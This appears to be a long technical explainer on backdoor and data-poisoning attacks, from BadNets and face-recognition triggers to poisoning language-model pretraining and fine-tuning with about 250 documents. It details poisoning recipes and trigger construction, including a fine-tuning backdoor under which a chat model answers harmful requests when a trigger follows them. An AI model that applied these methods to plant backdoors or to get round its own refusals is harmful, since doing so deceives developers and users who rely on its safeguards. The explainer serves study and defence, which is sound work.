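# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on neural networks, and their extension to machine unlearning

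## How training data shapes a network, and what poisoning changes

A backdoor attack tampers with a neural network's training, usually by adding or altering some of the training examples. The trained network behaves normally until a secret pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then it produces the output the attacker chose. The first backdoored networks date from 2017 and recognised handwritten digits and street signs. By 2026 such attacks also targeted language models, the agents that run on them, and machine unlearning, a family of techniques for making a trained model lose chosen data or knowledge. In attacks on unlearning, the attacker makes the model appear to have forgotten something that it still recalls when the trigger is present.

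### Examples, loss and weights

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values, passes them through successive layers of simple arithmetic and puts out one probability for each possible class. The class with the highest probability is its answer. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the neural-network backdoor, layer $i$ computes

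$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights (strictly, weights and biases) and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. An engineer chooses the number and size of the layers. Training supplies the weights.

For that it needs examples, each an input $x$ paired with a label $z$, such as a photograph and the words "stop sign". A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's output is from the label, and training looks for the weights $\Theta$ that make the total loss over all $S$ examples as small as possible:

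$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Nobody can find the exact weights that minimize the loss for a large network, so the computer lowers the loss in small steps. It starts with random weights, takes a handful of examples, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on them. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next handful. After enough steps, the network usually gives sensible answers for inputs that weren't in its training data.

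The training loss is a sum over examples, and it doesn't record where each one came from. A picture that a stranger uploaded last week affects the weights in the same way as one that a specialist checked twice. Engineers test the trained network on a validation set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training, but a good score is evidence only about inputs that resemble those examples.

A person could in principle look at every training example for a small classifier, but a language model has far too many. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists about 15 trillion training tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for the model Apertus 8B, 15.6 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person reading day and night would need more than 80,000 years to read the smallest of these datasets. Some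 training text also has no human author. The developers of the *K2-Horizon* (2026) models used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text in pretraining. Outsiders often cannot sample the data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of how developers document their pretraining, classed 27 of its 41 selected models as open only in their weights, without the broader access to development resources that others would need to reproduce them. A finished model's behaviour therefore depends on data that its makers have filtered by program but never read in full.

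### Three things an attacker may want

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering examples in its training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, sorts the attacks by the attacker's aim. A street-sign classifier can illustrate each type.

In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants to reduce the classifier's overall accuracy. The poisoned examples shift the boundary between "stop sign" and "speed limit" until ordinary stop signs land on the wrong side of it. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the network to misread one chosen input, or a small set of them, and read everything else correctly. The target might be a particular photograph of a stop sign, which the attacker leaves unaltered. A backdoor makes the network misread any stop sign that carries, for example, a yellow sticker.

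Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's score on the validation set, so a user who checks the score will discard the model. A targeted attack stays hidden unless the validation set happens to include the chosen photograph, and a backdoor stays hidden unless the set includes the trigger. However, a backdoor attacker has to act twice, once on the training data and again on the inputs at test time. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both. The attacker can reuse the trigger, because the sticker works on signs that nobody had photographed when the model was trained.

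*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts backdoors as one kind of targeted poisoning, while other authors use "data poisoning" only for attacks without a trigger. The three-way division is more useful for understanding backdoors because it separates attacks that use a trigger from those that don't.

Newcomers often confuse attacks with these three aims with adversarial examples, which are altered inputs to an honestly trained network. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversarial attacker as someone who has no access to the training data and adds a perturbation, usually too faint to notice, to the input of a finished model. For example, researchers had already made stickers that cause an honestly trained network to misread a stop sign, but they had to search for a pattern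 that exploited the network's existing weaknesses. Someone who poisons the training can choose any sticker, including an inconspicuous one. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models" and expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed. A backdoor relies on what neural networks are built to do, which is to recognise some property of an input and treat inputs with that property differently.

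### Poisoning before deep learning

Poisoning predates the current wave of neural networks. Its first targets were security programs, which have to learn from material that their opponents produce. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise internet worms (malicious programs that spread from machine to machine). One of Polygraph's methods collected samples of a worm's traffic and used the set of byte strings that occurred in all of them as the worm's signature. A filter then blocked any traffic containing the whole set.

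The attack gives the learner too much to find. The worm's author invents $\alpha$ meaningless strings and puts each one into each copy of the worm with probability $p$. Among the $s$ copies that Polygraph collects, about $\alpha p^s$ of these strings will turn up every time by chance, and they enter the signature. Any later copy that lacks even one of them gets through, so the filter misses an expected share of

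$$1 - p^{\alpha p^s}$$

The worm's author does best by including each string with probability $p = e^{-1/s}$. With 400 strings and 100 collected copies, $p$ is about 99%, and the filter then misses roughly 77% of later copies. In Newsome and colleagues' analysis, this could let a worm infect 33% of vulnerable machines when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%. Checking the labels would not have helped, because every sample in the training pool was a real worm with a correct label.

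In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described two attacks on the free spam filter SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. In the first attack, the attacker sends emails containing an entire dictionary. The victim correctly marks them as spam, and the next retraining raises the spam scores of ordinary words. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most people would have been better off without it. The second, the "focused attack", targeted a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the message still changed its classification in 60% of trials. The focused attack already had most of the features of targeted poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues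 date to 2017.

These attacks relied on quirks of particular programs. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, instead calculated how to alter a training point to increase errors. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its solution shifts smoothly as a training point moves, so the shift can be predicted. The researchers took an image of a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label, computed which small change to its pixels would most increase the classifier's errors, made that change, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. In the runs they show, on pairs of digits such as 7 and 1, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

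The training set held only 100 images, and the attacker knew all of them. Biggio and colleagues call such complete knowledge generally unrealistic, but defend assuming it as a way of measuring the worst case. Later work keeps the form of the calculation, in which the attacker optimises the poison while accounting for how the victim's optimisation will respond to it.

### Who the attacker is

A result like that means little without its threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. Most work on backdoors assumes one of two kinds of attacker.

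One kind of attacker is an outsider who can only contribute data. This person puts up a web page, uploads a picture or sends an email, and hopes that a developer collects it. Biggio and colleagues had this situation in mind when they noted that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data for it. The outsider controls only a small part of the data. Often other people assign the labels, so the poisoned data has to look right to them.

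The other is the trainer. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who cannot afford the computing power and sends a training set and a description of the network to a company, which returns the weights. The user tests the network on a private validation set and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a threshold $a^*$. As long as the network passes this test, the company can do anything, including adding examples, changing labels, altering the learning algorithm's settings, and even setting weights by hand. Someone who publishes a pretrained model for others to download and adapt has much the same freedom.

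A malicious trainer can poison a third of the training data as easily as a small fraction of it. An experiment showing that a backdoor works with a third of the data poisoned therefore gives almost no evidence about the risk from a stranger's web pages. The risk from an outsider depends on how little poisoned data is enough to plant a backdoor.

### Three numbers

Suppose a street-sign classifier trains on 50,000 images, 500 of which an attacker has poisoned. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, is 1%. After training, the network correctly classifies 9,600 of 10,000 ordinary test images, so its clean accuracy is 96%. A tester then adds the trigger to 1,000 images of stop signs, and the network classifies 970 of them as speed-limit signs, as the attacker intended, so the attack success rate is 97%.

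Clean accuracy and attack success rate both need to be compared with the results of a network trained on unpoisoned data. Clean accuracy gives the user no reason for suspicion if that network would have scored 96.2%, but it does if that network would have scored 99%. The success rate needs a baseline because a network trained on unpoisoned data would also mistake a few of those stop signs for speed limits. The success rate must also be measured only on images outside the attacker's chosen class, or correct answers would count as successes.

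The poisoning rate is the hardest of the three to compare across papers, because authors divide by different totals. If a training set of 50,000 images includes 5,000 stop signs, and 500 of those are poisoned, the rate is 1% of the whole set but 10% of the class. The rate also depends on the unit being counted. When the dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together.

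### How language models train

A classifier is usually trained in one stage, but a language model is trained in several, each on a different kind of data.

- Pretraining has the model predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text, which leaves it with broad knowledge but, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts it, a tendency to treat an instruction as text to continue.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on example instructions paired with good responses.
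- Preference learning uses comparisons in which people or other models have picked the better of two answers, either to train a separate "reward model" that scores answers or to adjust the language model directly.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and reinforces those that score well, where the score may come from a reward model or, in the variant that Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes, from a program such as a unit test.

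Developers vary the training stages. The contents of *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, include all four stages and two more between the first and the second, one of them for handling long texts. An attacker may therefore have several places to insert poison, and the word "poison" alone doesn't identify which one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that authors even apply the word to documents that a finished model looks up while answering, which don't change its weights.

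### Taking data out again

In machine unlearning, a developer changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge. The original motive was to comply with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which give people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a record from a database does not change the weights of a model already trained on it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, give the standard definition. Split the training data $\mathcal{D}$ into the part to remove, $\mathcal{D}_u$, and the remainder, $\mathcal{D}_r$. These are the forget set and the retain set. If $A$ is the training procedure, the original model is $A(\mathcal{D})$, and a model that never saw the unwanted data is $A(\mathcal{D}_r)$. An unlearning procedure $\bar{A}$ starts from the original model and should produce one that nobody can tell from the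 retrained one:

$$\bar{A}(\mathcal{D}_u, A(\mathcal{D})) \approx A(\mathcal{D}_r)$$

Exact unlearning retrains the model without the forget set, usually with some arrangement that avoids repeating all of the work. Approximate unlearning instead edits the existing weights to try to remove the forget set's influence without changing how the model behaves on the retain set. Retraining a model with trillions of training tokens after every request is impractical, so unlearning for such models is approximate in practice. For language models, the forget set is often a sample of text about some subject, used to represent knowledge that the model may have learned from thousands of other sources.

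Approximate unlearning has to be tested to see whether it worked, and Li and colleagues point out that the company doing it may have reasons to cheat, such as saving money or preserving the model's performance. A tester can ask a model only a limited number of questions. A model that answers all of them as the retrained model would may still differ on a question nobody asked, just as a backdoored classifier can pass validation and fail when the sticker is present. Backdoored unlearning exploits this limit of testing. Whoever carries out the unlearning does it so that the forgotten knowledge returns when a trigger is present. This is easily confused with using unlearning as a remedy, in which a defender who has found the poisoned examples makes them the forget set and tries to remove an existing backdoor.

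## The first neural-network backdoors: a trigger paired with a chosen label

Gu and colleagues showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in an ordinary image classifier by changing only its weights. Training on altered data produced those weights, so nobody had to work them out by hand. A more obvious design would run a second network alongside the classifier to detect the trigger, with a final layer that substitutes the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. A malicious training company could not deliver that design, because the customer specified the layers and would notice the extra parts.

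### The BadNets recipe

Let $\Theta^*$ be the weights an honest trainer would have returned and $\Theta^{adv}$ the attacker's. Let $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equal 1 if the input $x$ carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let $l(x)$ be the label the attacker wants for $x$. The attack has to meet two conditions. One is the customer's accuracy threshold on the validation set:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

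The attacker never sees $D_{valid}$, so the network has to be accurate in general. The other condition concerns triggered inputs:

$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \mathcal{P}(x) = 1$$

Here $\arg\max F$ is the network's answer. The inequality is needed because a trigger is useless if an honestly trained network would have given the same answer. Gu and colleagues also allow a looser version, in which the attacker accepts any wrong label.

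The procedure is short:

1. Pick a fraction $p$ of the training images at random.
2. Copy each of them and add the trigger to the copy.
3. Give each copy the label $l(x)$.
4. Add the copies to the training set, leave the originals in place, and retrain.

The training set now contains, for example, a handwritten 7 labelled "7" and the same 7 with a bright dot in the corner labelled "8". The two images differ only in the dot, so the network must learn weights that respond to it in order to fit both labels. In some runs the training error did not converge until the researchers changed the step size or the number of examples per step, settings that a trainer controls but someone who only contributes data does not.

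### Digits and street signs

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network without the backdoor was 99.5% accurate on these images. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. The researchers checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

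The first attack made the network label one digit as another. Across all 90 pairs of digits, with the single-pixel trigger, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the attacker's label. A second attack relabelled every digit as the next one up, which is harder because the network must still recognise the digit to give the attacker's label. Average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network without a backdoor. Average error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, was 0.56%.

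These attacks poisoned a large share of the training images. Gu and colleagues plot results with 10%, 33% and 50% of them poisoned. Poisoning more images made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on clean images, and 10% was already enough for the attack to work.

For street signs, the researchers used 8,612 photographs from US roads and a network that locates a sign and then classifies it as a stop sign, a speed limit or a warning. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The researchers pasted them digitally onto the lower part of the sign. The backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the triggered stop signs as speed limits, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor.

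Those averages conceal a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class assigned to all the mislabelled stop signs. The bomb network's accuracy on this class was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the baseline network. A customer who checked each class separately would have had reason to be suspicious.

The researchers then stuck a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a trigger added by software during training can work as a physical object.

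In another version, the attacker gave every triggered sign a random wrong label, and accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. The network trained without poisoned data scored 82.0% on triggered signs and 90.0% on clean ones, so the yellow square lowered accuracy by about eight points even without a backdoor.

### What the trigger did inside the network

Image classifiers of this kind begin with convolutional layers. These layers contain filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to simple patterns such as edges. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to detect only the trigger. They found no such filters in the sign networks, and suspect that this is partly because the signs, and so the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles.

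The last convolutional layer was more revealing. The researchers averaged the output of each neuron, a single unit of the layer, over clean signs and over signs with the trigger. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the rest hardly changed. Averages can't establish that each of these neurons behaves this way on every image. The researchers got better evidence by altering the neurons and observing the effect on the attack.

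### Backdoors in downloaded models

They did this in their second scenario, transfer learning, in which the user downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task. The user typically keeps the convolutional layers, which detect shapes useful for many tasks, and retrains the final layers on new data. The attacker uploads a backdoored US sign network, and the victim retrains its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three.

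The layers that connected the trigger to a wrong label are gone, and all the new data is clean, but the victim kept the neurons that detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues tried to increase these neurons' influence by multiplying their input weights by a factor $k$ before the upload.

| Network retrained on Swedish signs | Accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
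| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without strengthening, the effect is modest, with accuracy on triggered signs about nine points below the honest network's. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches the version with $k = 20$, which also loses more than four points on clean signs. The trigger still disturbs the network, but the attacker can no longer choose the resulting mistake because retraining has removed the link to a particular label. The table does support the claim about the neurons, since strengthening them increased the damage.

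A user has to download the backdoored model first. In the longer version of the paper, from 2019, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of trained networks. Of 27 models with a description page, 20 listed no hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file and used to check whether it has changed. One popular model listed a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments below it mentioned this. Keras, a widely used programming library, did list hashes, but a bug kept its download function from checking them, so it accepted a model even after the researchers had replaced the listed hash with zeros. Working hashes would expose a file that somebody replaced after publication, but not a backdoor that the model's author added before publishing it.

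### An attacker who only contributes data

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which appeared a few months after BadNets, considers a much weaker attacker. This attacker cannot see the training set, does not know the network's design and has no control over training. The attacker can only add some labelled images to the training set, as could an employee who collects photographs for a company's face-recognition door system. The researchers trained a face-recognition network on a dataset of about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people, and kept the images for making poison separate from the rest.

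The smallest attack used five poisoned images in a training set of 600,000. All five were copies of one photograph of a face, with slight random noise added, and were labelled as the same wrong person. In each of ten runs, the trained network identified the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies as that person. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poison. This attack is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor, because it works only on one picture and its near-duplicates.

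For a trigger that works on any face, Chen and colleagues blended a pattern $k$ into each image $x$:

$$\alpha \cdot k + (1 - \alpha) \cdot x$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, every pixel is one fifth pattern and four fifths face. At this setting, a Hello Kitty cartoon is visible as a watermark, but a pattern of random coloured dots is hard to see. The researchers blended the dots into 115 faces at this setting and labelled every face as the target person.

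The attacker can use a different $\alpha$ after training. When the researchers showed the trained network new faces blended at $\alpha = 0.2$, the attack worked on 53.74% of them. At 0.5 it worked on 97.43%, and accuracy on ordinary faces was still 97.82%. An attacker can thus keep the trigger faint in the training set, where a person might look at it, and make it stronger during the attack, when perhaps only a machine processes the image.

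An attacker can't blend dots into their own face in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also tested glasses as triggers. With 57 poisoned images containing faintly drawn purple sunglasses, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on faces wearing the sunglasses at full strength. Black-framed glasses were far less effective. Even a large pair, drawn just as faintly into 57 images, gave a success rate of 7.25%, though 577 images were enough for every pair they tried. They suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

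Real glasses were less reliable triggers than drawn ones. Five friends each posed from five angles in the same pair of sunglasses and the same pair of reading glasses. Poisoning with drawn glasses alone was not enough, so the attacker also had to contribute real photographs of other people wearing the same pair. With the sunglasses, two of the five friends fooled the network from every angle after 40 poisoned images, but the other three still failed from some angles after 200.

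The 115 poisoned images are about 0.02% of the training set, but they would make up about a fifth of the images labeled as the target, since the dataset averages roughly 470 images per person. The training procedure drew 90 images per person in each pass, regardless of how many that person had, so the poisoned share of the target's class mattered rather than the share of the whole training set. Later research studied how few poisoned images an attack needs.

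Chen and colleagues' poisoned images are also plainly mislabeled. Each shows one person's face under another person's name, and the attack depends on nobody comparing the two. In their test, automatically discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones.

### An attacker who has the model but not its data

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who downloads a trained public model, changes it and republishes it. The attacker has every weight but none of the training data, which publishers often keep private. *Neural Trojans* (2017) had already described a similar danger, in which a vendor sells a trained network with a hidden function.

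Liu and colleagues tried stamping a logo on other public photographs and training a face-recognition network a little further on them. The logo worked on the new faces, but it worked on only 36% of the people in the network's original training data. Light retraining changes the weights too little to override what the network had learned about those people.

Their solution was to stop choosing the trigger in advance and compute one that the network already responds to strongly. The attacker picks a shape and position for the trigger and then an internal neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. A mask $M$ has the value 1 for pixels inside the shape and 0 elsewhere. If $f_n(x)$ is the neuron's output and $t$ a high target value for it, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the image:

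$$\text{cost} = (t - f_n(x))^2, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \eta \left( \frac{\partial\, \text{cost}}{\partial x} \circ M \right)$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so nothing outside the shape changes, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Unlike ordinary training, this procedure changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. In one case it raised a neuron's output from 0 to 107. The result is a garish patch of colour in the shape the attacker chose, such as a square or the Apple logo.

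The attacker makes replacement training data in much the same way. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker starts with an average face and adjusts its pixels until the network classifies it as that person with very high confidence. The resulting pictures mostly look nothing like those people to a human, but training on them helps the network retain what it had learned. Finally, the attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output on pairs of pictures. Each pair consists of a generated picture with its correct label and a copy with the trigger added, labelled as the target.

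Liu and colleagues tested this on classifiers for faces, speech, age and the sentiment of sentences. Accuracy on clean data fell by 0.2 to 3.5 points, and the triggers worked on 88.6% to 100% of inputs. The team also altered a network that steered a car in a simulator. When a particular billboard stood by the road, the car veered off the track to the right.

The success rate on faces from the original data fell from 91.6% to 47.4% when the neuron was chosen at random, and to 18.7% when the trigger was computed to push directly towards the target's name, without using an internal neuron.

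This backdoor also survived adaptation to a new task but was weakened, as the Swedish one was. After the researchers retrained the last two layers of the age network to classify gender, with two possible answers, it was 76.2% accurate on clean faces and 56.0% accurate on triggered ones. A network without the backdoor was 76.7% accurate on clean faces and 74.8% accurate on triggered ones.

The attack takes less time than training a large network from scratch, which Liu and colleagues estimate takes weeks to months. They write that their attack takes less than a day, but their own timings for the face network add up to about three and a half days on a laptop.

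### What each attacker needs

| | Malicious trainer | Data contributor | Model republisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has | Training data, network design, control of training | A way to add labelled examples | The finished weights |
| Lacks | The user's validation images | Training data, network design, control of training | The original training data |
| Trigger | Free choice | Free choice, but some need ten times as much poison | Free choice of outline; the network determines the rest |
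| Poison in the experiments | At least 10% of the digit images | 57 to 577 images for drawn glasses | Synthetic images, used in a short retraining |

The data contributor has the least access but is the hardest attacker to exclude. A company can avoid the malicious trainer by training its own networks, and the republisher by getting models only from their original authors and checking the hashes. Neither precaution helps against poisoned data, because the company unknowingly installs the backdoor itself when it correctly trains a network on that data.

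### Why ordinary validation misses all three

A backdoor stays hidden if no validation image carries the trigger, and a larger validation set from the same source does not help. Even a few triggered images may not reveal it. If a backdoored network and a clean one differ only on triggered inputs, and a fraction $q$ of the validation images carries the trigger, their validation accuracies differ by at most $q$.

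For the bright pixel in the digit images, $q$ is zero. For a yellow note on a stop sign, $q$ might be one picture in many thousands, and one more error would go unnoticed among the 10% of signs that the honestly trained network misclassifies. The attacker's two conditions apply to separate sets of inputs, and the validation set tests only one condition. This argument holds whether the backdoor came from a trainer, a contributor or a republisher.

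A user who suspects a backdoor can test possible triggers, but can't tell when a guess is close. When Chen and colleagues tried other glasses and other patterns on their poisoned networks, the attack success rate was 0%.

An attacker can even use a good score on a public test set to lure people into choosing a backdoored model. Liu and colleagues retrained a backdoored VGG16, a well-known image classifier, on data that included public validation images. It then scored 2.7 points higher than the original on those images, and the trigger worked at least 99% of the time.

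A clumsy attack can still show in a network's errors on clean data. The bomb network, for example, performed poorly on speed-limit signs. Liu and colleagues found that their backdoored face network's wrong predictions were concentrated on the target person, while the original network's were spread almost evenly. They propose this difference as a possible way to detect such attacks.

Testing a classifier cannot expose every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but infeasible to forge without a secret key. An applicant who has bought the right code hides it in insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and the classifier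 approves the loan. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank has no feasible way to find, by submitting applications, even one that the tampered and untampered classifiers treat differently. For certain simple kinds of network, they prove that even full access to the weights and the training data would not help the bank detect the backdoor.

These proofs are about a malicious trainer who builds the backdoor directly, without poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense, because they tend to leave statistical traces that someone with access to the network's internals can find.

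## Why a network learns the trigger, and how few poisoned examples it takes

Attackers in the early experiments poisoned anything from five images to half of the training set. The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs depends on how strongly the clean examples counteract it. Even a classifier with only two weights can show why they may not counteract it at all.

### A classifier with two weights

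Suppose a classifier has to tell speed-limit signs from stop signs and receives two numbers for each picture. The natural feature $s$ sums up the look of the sign, and is $+1$ for a speed limit and $-1$ for a stop sign. The trigger feature $t$ is 1 if the sign carries a yellow sticker and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes the score $ws + bt$ and converts it into a probability with the logistic function:

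$$P(\text{speed limit}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ws + bt)}}$$

Suppose training on clean signs has brought $w$ to 4. A clean stop sign then scores $-4$, which means a 98% probability of "stop". If $b = 0$, adding a sticker does not change the score. If $b = 8$, a stop sign with a sticker scores $-4 + 8 = 4$, and the classifier classifies it as a speed limit sign with 98% confidence. Clean signs have $t = 0$, so $b$ does not affect their scores or the classifier's accuracy on them.

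Each training step changes $b$ by the product of the step size, the classifier's error on the example and $t$. For a clean example $t$ is zero, so clean examples don't change $b$, however large it is. A poisoned example, here a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit", increases $b$. The error on the poisoned example falls from 0.98 at the start to 0.5 when $b$ reaches 4 and 0.02 when $b$ reaches 8.

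With a step size of 0.1 and $w$ held at 4, $b$ passes 4 after about 50 poisoned examples, and the classifier then misreads stop signs with stickers. $b$ reaches 8 after about 630. Mixing in a thousand clean examples or a billion would change neither figure, so in this classifier $b$ depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the training data.

The toy leaves out some ways in which clean data could count. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, including the steps on clean examples. If the decay has strength $\lambda$ and a share $\pi$ of the examples is poisoned, then after long training $b$ settles where the two forces balance:

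$$\frac{\pi}{1 + e^{\,b-4}} = \lambda b$$

To hold $b$ at 4, the attacker must poison a share $\pi = 8\lambda$ of the training data, rather than a fixed number of examples. The first poisoned stop sign also pushes $w$ down as hard as 55 clean examples push it up, though this effect weakens as $b$ grows. A real network has no weight reserved for stickers, so the trigger acts through weights that clean examples also adjust, and clean training can damage a backdoor by accident.

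The toy model therefore gives opposite answers for a single pass through the data and for long training with weight decay. Only experiments can show which case is closer to a language model.

### 250 documents

Earlier work on poisoning a language model's pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens, and larger models would require more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch.

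The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

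The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave them no visible protection. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training at every size, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

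This first answer from the toy model doesn't hold for every kind of poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoning without a trigger harms a language model's performance on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the share of poisoned data. In the toy model, an attacker with that aim would have to move $w$, and every clean example pushes $w$ back.

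### Density, order and forgetting

To vary the conditions using less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its published intermediate checkpoints. The new backdoor switched the output from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor succeeded about equally often in runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

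The share of poisoned examples in a batch (the examples used for one adjustment of the weights) had a small effect. The model needed more poisoned examples when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that the backdoor needs a certain number of successive adjustments, which a few heavily poisoned batches don't provide. An attacker who scatters documents over the web would rarely produce such batches.

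They also inserted the poison a quarter, half and almost all of the way through Pythia's original training, keeping the step size the same. Four batches made up entirely of poison were enough each time, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen made no difference.

Further training on clean text slowly lowered the backdoor's success rate over at least 1,700 steps. Backdoors that had all started near 100% faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but three mixtures are too few to derive a rule. The toy model can't reproduce this fading because its clean examples never affect $b$.

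### Fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The models still refused when the trigger was absent or when a similar phrase replaced it. However, the added examples were harmless requests. They always included equal numbers of refused harmful requests and poisoned ones, so they did not test whether more refusals would have weakened the attack.

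The experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo close part of that gap, because their clean and poisoned examples were questions of the same kind, answered in English or in German. The attack passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The formula Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs implies that the largest dataset needs about five more poisoned examples than the smallest for the same success rate, though they warn that other formulas would fit as well. The step size mattered much more. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90, as we would expect from the toy.

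The timing of the poison during training also mattered. In the Llama fine-tuning, poison worked best when it was spread evenly. Poison at the start mostly wore off during later clean training, and poison at the end did little if the step size had shrunk by then. Souly and colleagues also tried a stand-in for safety training, in which the backdoored models learned to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero on Pythia. This test favours the defender, because the examples target the behaviour that the attacker planted.

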